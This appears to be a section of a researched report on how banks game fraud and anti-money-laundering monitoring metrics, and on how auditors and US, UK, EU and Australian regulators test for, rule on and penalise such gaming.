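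Chang and colleagues' test on real data is weaker evidence. They used records of 37,893 people in Medicare, the US health programme for older people, to rank states by how readily providers diagnosed diabetes. Nobody knows the true ranking, so they compared theirs with 104 statistics about each state's health care. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which researchers already suspected of more gaming. But only one of the five had a p-value below 0.05, and with 104 comparisons, chance alone would produce about five p-values that low. They call the analysis exploratory and recommend running the method alongside existing audits, without acting on its results, before anyone adopts it.

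### Who controls the test?

All of these tests can fail if the people being audited control them. For example, a fraud manager who chooses which closed alerts the second reviewers see can pick easy ones. The auditor can prevent this by drawing a random sample after the month ends from a complete list of closed alerts, including those closed by software.

Who can change a test matters just as much. At Bank of America, the head of financial crimes ordered the repeat of the unfavourable test, which concerned the financial crimes department itself. A safer procedure is to write down the method and the pass mark beforehand, and to let only the auditors authorise a repeat. If they find a mistake, they should report both results and explain what they corrected.

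An independent result is also of little use if the only people who see it have a reason to ignore it. The OCC's December 2024 order required Bank of America's board to appoint a compliance committee of at least three members, most of them directors who were not employees or officers of the bank or its affiliates. FinCEN's 2026 order requires the bank to hire a consultant to assess whether its monitoring technology is effective, Crowley and Priamursky report. An outside consultant earns no bonus based on the size of the caseload, but the bank still pays the fee and supplies the data. Outside directors may also lack the knowledge to question a technical report. Auditors should therefore be able to take data directly from the bank's systems and send their findings to the board without a manager's approval.

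### Can the audit measure become a target?

An audit measure can become a target like any other indicator. Suppose a bank pays its fraud team a bonus for detecting planted cases, and the auditor always plants them in accounts less than 30 days old. The team writes a rule that flags large transfers from new accounts, and detection of planted cases rises from 52% to 95%, while detection of real fraud may hardly change. The auditor can check for this by sampling transactions below the threshold, since that sample doesn't depend on the planted patterns.

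Blind review can lead analysts to escalate more harmless alerts if they lose pay whenever a second reviewer disagrees with their decision to close an alert.

A team could also distort the ranking by changing the data that the method uses. If Team B labels 200 of its closed high-risk alerts as low-risk, its closure rates become 690 of 700 (98.6%) for low-risk alerts and 200 of 300 (66.7%) for high-risk ones. Its closure rate on an even mix falls from 89% to about 83%, although it has closed the same alerts. Chang and colleagues assume that nobody manipulates this background data, so an auditor would have to check the risk labels separately.

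Secrecy protects an indicator only for a while. If the board reverses a threshold change after every bad customer survey, the fraud team will eventually work out what the survey measures. Secrecy also makes it harder for an honest team to challenge a mistaken result. Auditors can publish the method after each review and use different planted patterns and samples in the next one.

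## What do regulators require of these systems?

Regulators require few of the tests that reveal metric gaming. The main US, UK and EU rules on fraud and money-laundering systems require banks to validate their models, check their own compliance and report suspicious activity. None expressly requires a bank to estimate how much fraud its system missed. Regulators have still penalised banks under broader duties for setting thresholds that kept suspicious activity from investigators, often years later and using the banks' own test results.

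### Validating a model

For more than a decade, the main US guidance on checking bank models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011. It defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, and it covered methods that rely partly on expert judgment. A fraud score fits that definition, and a points total like Bank of America's probably does too, even though it followed fixed rules.

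The agencies expected banks to check that a model's design was sound, monitor the model in use, and compare its outputs with what happened. The comparison is the closest to a test for missed fraud, but SR 11-7 did not mention missed fraud, and a bank can make the comparison using only the outcomes it knows about. This is how the bank in the worked example could calculate a detection rate of 76.9% instead of 50%. The guidance gave validators a reason to ask for a random sample of approved payments, but it did not require the bank to take one.

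The UK counterpart is SS1/23, published in May 2023 by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Since May 2024 it has applied to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, so it doesn't cover many smaller banks and payment firms. Firms must keep a list of their models, rank them by risk, and have independent staff validate them. The authority also wants firms to consider similar controls for complex decision rules that don't count as models but have a large effect on the business. That would cover a system like Event Processor even if its owner didn't call it a model. SS1/23 does not specifically require a test for missed fraud either.

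Guidance binds banks less than law does. A rule that US agencies adopted in 2021 bars them from taking enforcement action against a bank merely for departing from guidance. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that they did not have to validate every model each year.

Bank of America already had unfavourable validation reports and did not act on them, so stricter validation would have added little. In principle, SR 11-7 addressed this weakness by calling for the people who challenge a model to have enough influence to get it changed.

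### The duty to monitor

The Bank Secrecy Act is binding, but it leaves the design of monitoring to the bank. FinCEN requires a US bank's anti-money-laundering program to include internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer, training, and continuing checks on customers, including transaction monitoring. The rules do not specify how the independent testers should work, so testers could confirm that investigators handled 500 cases correctly without reviewing any alert that did not become a case.

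The reporting duty is broader than the testing duty. A transaction can be suspicious because the money comes from crime, because someone arranged it to avoid a report, or because it makes no sense for that customer and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation. A bank must report activity it has "reason to suspect", so the duty can apply even if no employee suspected anything.

The OCC relied on broad duties of this kind in December 2024. Vixio quotes the OCC's finding that Bank of America had a "systemic failure to ensure that its transaction monitoring system had appropriate thresholds". No regulation sets the number of points needed to open a case, and no single number could suit every bank. But with such broad duties, a bank may not learn that its threshold was inappropriate until examiners have studied years of results.

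The manual shared by federal examiners warns banks more directly against setting the volume of alerts and investigations solely to match their staffing. U.S. Bank's caps conflicted with that advice. However, the manual is also guidance, and the word "solely" leaves room for a bank that can give a second reason for its limits.

### New York's attempt to ban it

New York State came closest to prohibiting this kind of metric gaming. In December 2015, its Department of Financial Services published a draft regulation, Part 504, that would have barred a bank from changing its monitoring program to avoid or reduce suspicious activity reports. It would also have barred changes made because the bank lacked the resources to review its alerts.

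The department removed that ban from the final text, which has applied since January 2017. Instead, a bank that finds part of its program in need of material improvement must document the problem and its plans to fix it, and keep the documents available for inspection. The final text also requires a bank to:

- test the system from data entry to output, before and after introducing it
- document its detection rules and thresholds, and keep checking that they still suit the bank's risks
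- control, report and audit changes to the program
- fund the program and employ or hire qualified people
- certify compliance each year through its board or a senior officer

There is a good argument for dropping the ban. Suppose a rule produces 1,000 alerts a month and investigators have found nothing reportable among the last 20,000. A bank that is short of investigators should probably switch the rule off, but the draft could have made that illegal because the shortage was the reason for the change. A manager with worse motives could have avoided the ban by recording a different reason.

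The duty to document problems is easier to enforce, since an inspector can compare when a bank identified a fault with when it fixed it. But the duty applies only to faults the bank has identified, so a bank that stops testing below its threshold has less to document. The requirement to keep reviewing thresholds should prevent this, although the text does not specify a below-threshold sample.

Part 504 covers banks and certain other firms with a New York licence. Bank of America, U.S. Bank and TD Bank's US business operate under national charters, so even the 2015 draft would not have applied to them.

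### FinCEN's proposal of April 2026

FinCEN (2026) proposed in April to "fundamentally reform" the monitoring programs of banks and ten other types of financial business, including casinos, insurers and brokers. It wants programs that are more useful to law enforcement and less burdensome for firms. In 2020 FinCEN had already asked whether it should define an effective program partly by whether it gives the authorities highly useful information. Many of the 111 responses supported the general aim, but firms complained that unclear or inconsistent expectations from examiners made it hard to decide where to put their resources.

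Congress passed the Anti-Money Laundering Act, which became law on 1 January 2021. The Act's negotiators said the existing system was built on individual reports and designed for decades-old technology. They wanted law enforcement to give banks more feedback. In 2024, FinCEN proposed new program rules that included a formal risk assessment and board oversight. The 2026 proposal replaces that version.

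Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes three changes that would affect how regulators deal with a badly set threshold:

- The proposal separates setting up a program from maintaining it. For maintenance, regulators could act only against "significant or systemic" failures.
- Regulators would not second-guess a firm's reasonable decisions about where to put its resources or its conclusions about particular risks.
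- Bank regulators would have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice, and a chance to comment, before formally finding a deficiency or violation.

The public had until 9 June 2026 to comment. The rule was still a proposal on 20 July, when Gibson Dunn published its summary, and FinCEN's *Press Releases* for October and November announce no final version. The existing program rules therefore appear to remain in force. The November releases also include a separate proposal to strengthen checks on customers, so not all of FinCEN's plans reduce the burden on banks.

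Rules that FinCEN proposed on 1 April 2026 could also help regulators find gaming, because they would reward people who report violations of the Bank Secrecy Act and certain sanctions laws. If the information leads to penalties above $1 million, the person could receive up to 30% of what the government collects. Audit and compliance staff are the employees most likely to know that a manager has repeated a test or reduced the weights. They would qualify after waiting 120 days, which gives their employer time to investigate and report the matter itself. The rules would also prohibit retaliation and stop employers from using employment contracts to keep staff from talking to the government.

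### The fraud exception in EU AI law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter duties for uses of AI that it classifies as high-risk. These include assessing whether a person is creditworthy, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. If a lender uses one model to estimate whether a loan applicant will repay and another to check whether the applicant is a real person, only the first is high-risk. Approving card payments is not on the high-risk list, so the exception matters mainly to lenders.

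The exception depends on what a model is for, which is sometimes ambiguous. A model that predicts which borrowers will never make a single payment will flag both invented borrowers and real ones in serious financial trouble. If the lender calls it a fraud model, the lender may escape the duties that apply to credit models. The lender would be gaming the classification if it used the model mainly to turn away poor but honest applicants.

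High-risk systems must have risk management, suitable training data, logs, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, July 2026). As of December 2026, neither of the lender's two models is subject to these duties.

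The EU's AI Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits, though its preamble distinguishes this from analysing suspicious transactions for signs of fraud by companies. EU data protection law limits fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, and often gives that person a right to human review. Honest applicants whom the system refuses can use this right, which helps to uncover false positives. It does little to uncover missed fraud, because a criminal whom the system approves has no reason to ask for a review.

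Classifying fraud models as high-risk might not have closed that gap. A lender could still report high accuracy from the incomplete labels it uses now, unless the technical standards required it to estimate the missing ones. EU payment firms have a more specific incentive because their fraud rates determine when they may skip a security check, but those rates have the weaknesses already described.

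### What regulators ordered in 2026

Regulators impose more detailed requirements after a firm has failed to comply. The table compares four cases from 2026 with the earlier TD Bank case. It draws on Gibson Dunn's summary, Orrick's *Texas bank consents to OCC BSA/AML order* (2026), a client note by the law firm Troutman, and reports on Bank of America and TD Bank by Crowley and Priamursky, Khaama Press (*Bank of America Faces $1.21 Billion in US Penalties Over Suspicious Transactions*) and FinCEN.

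| Firm | Main problem | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| Community Federal Savings Bank, April 2026 | Controls did not keep up with growth in payments | Compliance committee, action plan, consultant's assessment, look-back at suspicious activity reports |
| A Texas bank, June 2026 | Alleged deficiencies in its money-laundering program | Quarterly progress reports from the board, new risk assessment, stronger independent testing, qualified compliance officer |
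| UBS Financial Services, 2026 | Left a known fault in its automated monitoring uncorrected | Independent review covering four national security priorities |
| Bank of America, October 2026 | Kept suspicious activity from investigators | Consultant's assessment of its monitoring technology, third-party review of past transactions |
| TD Bank, October 2024 | Left most transactions out of its monitoring | Four years under an independent monitor |

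These orders go further than the general rules. The look-back at Community Federal also covers reports the bank has already filed, some of which may need correcting. FinCEN's order also requires Bank of America to keep its monitoring technology under appropriate oversight. A bank's internal validator can recommend such steps, but the bank can ignore the recommendation.

Regulators need to check that firms repair faulty monitoring systems, as the case of UBS Financial Services, a brokerage, shows. In 2018, FinCEN fined it $14.5 million, partly because its automated system did not properly monitor wires in foreign currencies. The firm promised to fix the problem soon. A new FinCEN investigation later found that it had not done so and had failed to monitor more than 50,000 further wires worth over $10 billion. The firm had not told FinCEN, which imposed a second penalty of $125 million. An independent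 test of the wire monitoring in 2019 could have revealed the failure before most of those wires were sent.

Quarterly reports can expose such delays, but a bank can also game them. A board could report that staff have completed 45 of 50 planned tasks, or 90%, even if the five unfinished tasks include the only one that would change what investigators see. The OCC would learn more from the yield below the threshold in each quarter.

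*Bank of America says it has completed a lot of work* (Azhar, Basil and Schroeder, 2026) reports that the bank moved staff to deal with the problems regulators had raised. The Legal 500 adds that OFAC did not reduce its settlement for cooperation or repairs, and that FinCEN criticised the bank for unreasonable delays in handing over material. Such delays make it harder for investigators to reconstruct what a bank knew.

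A fine deters a bank only if the bank expects to be caught. Suppose a bank saved $400 million, which fits FinCEN's estimate for Bank of America, and expected a penalty of $1.2 billion. Gaming would be profitable if the chance of a penalty was below 400 ÷ 1,200, or one in three. The costs of look-backs, consultants and lost business lower that break-even point, while keeping the savings for years before paying anything raises it. Regulators can raise the chance of detection more cheaply by requiring regular sampling than by waiting for a case large enough to justify a long investigation.

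### Too many reports

A bank can also report too much. Austrac, the Australian agency that receives suspicious activity reports, had warned banks by December 2025 against relying too heavily on AI to produce them, according to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it*. Katie Miller, Austrac's deputy chief executive, said the agency did not want large numbers of "low-quality" reports with plenty of data but little intelligence value. She was concerned that banks might file them simply to avoid penalties. Industry sources said Austrac officials had met several banks and privately reprimanded a major one.

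Miller also said that banks were tending towards fewer and better reports, so her warning was more about a risk than an established trend. The Decoder gives no figures for how many reports AI had written or how many of them were useless.

The incentive is easy to see. Suppose a report costs a bank c to write, and the regulator would charge it P for failing to report activity that proves criminal. If p is the chance that this happens, the bank saves money by filing whenever

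p > c ÷ P

If a report costs $200 to file and the penalty for not filing is $10,000, the bank files when the chance of a penalty is above 2%. If a language model cuts the cost to $5, the bank files when the chance is above 0.05%. The activity is no more suspicious than before, and the bank does not pay for the police officers who read the extra reports. If each report takes ten minutes to read, 100,000 extra reports would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten full-time staff.

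The software could produce these reports even if it detects and writes correctly. If managers treat the number of reports as evidence of good monitoring, they are gaming an indicator in the opposite direction from Bank of America, which gained from having fewer cases.

### Judging banks by results

Supporters of FinCEN's approach argue that a bank should not have to investigate thousands of weak alerts just to satisfy an examiner. If regulators judged the bank by how much its reports helped law enforcement, it could move investigators from routine alerts to serious cases. Austrac's warning supports this view, since banks may aim for volume if the regulator cares about it.

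Opponents can reply that a bank with more freedom over its resources may use it to cut alerts, and that nobody outside will see what it missed. The two sides disagree less about the aim than about whether a regulator can observe the result. An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose a bank's customers carry out 150 activities in a year that would interest the police:

| | Starting point | Higher threshold | Many AI-written reports |
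|---|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,000 | 400 | 5,000 |
| Useful reports | 100 | 80 | 110 |
| Share of reports that are useful | 10% | 20% | 2.2% |
| Useful reports never filed | 50 | 70 | 40 |

A regulator that counts reports would prefer the last column. One that looks at the share of reports that are useful would prefer the higher threshold, although the police would then receive 20 fewer useful reports. Only the bottom row shows what each choice misses. The police cannot supply that figure because they never see the unfiled reports, so someone has to sample the activity that the bank did not report.

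The documented cases do not show that the older, more prescriptive approach worked well. Bank of America, U.S. Bank and TD Bank all ran faulty monitoring for years under the existing rules. Anyone defending the current rules has to explain why adding similar duties would have worked better.

But the cases also cast doubt on the assumption that banks will use extra freedom well. U.S. Bank based its caps on staff numbers, which is the kind of resource decision that FinCEN proposes not to second-guess if it is reasonable. Prosecutors could show that the caps were a poor decision because the bank had tested alerts below its thresholds. Without those tests, the bank could have defended the caps as reasonable more easily. A rule that protects reasonable decisions can therefore reward a bank for not testing, unless it also requires the bank to measure what it misses because of those decisions.

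Bank of America would probably still have faced action under the proposal, but the proposal might have delayed it. It would be hard to argue that nearly 8,900 missing reports and a fault that lasted for years were not significant or systemic, and the bank's test results would make its choice of resources hard to call reasonable. However, an examiner who saw a single bad test in 2019 would have had to decide whether it proved a systemic failure, and then give FinCEN 30 days' notice. The higher standard of proof matters more than the notice, because a month adds little to a failure of several years.

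TD Bank's gap might count as a failure to set up a program properly, in which case the "significant or systemic" limit would not apply. Willkie reports that the OCC found systemic breakdowns in Community Federal's controls and weak independent testing. That wording would also seem to meet the proposed standard. It is least clear how the standard would apply to banks whose faults are still small or whose testing is too poor to show how large they are.

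FinCEN has continued to penalise firms for spending too little. In March 2026, a month before it published the proposal, it fined the brokerage Canaccord Genuity $80 million and found that the firm's program had too few resources for its risks. In October it fined Bank of America. According to The Legal 500, the Treasury warned then that banks "cannot disregard mounting red flags or internal warnings about ineffective controls", even in the name of innovation. These fines weaken the argument that the government has stopped enforcing the rules, but they concern conduct under the existing rules, so they do not show how examiners would treat a bank that had cut its alerts under the new ones.

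A regulator could let banks choose their own thresholds and staffing if they report an estimate of how many cases they miss, with its margin of error, based on a random below-threshold sample that the examiner draws. Two people could complete the 500 reviews needed in the earlier example in a year at the workload that Bank of America expected.
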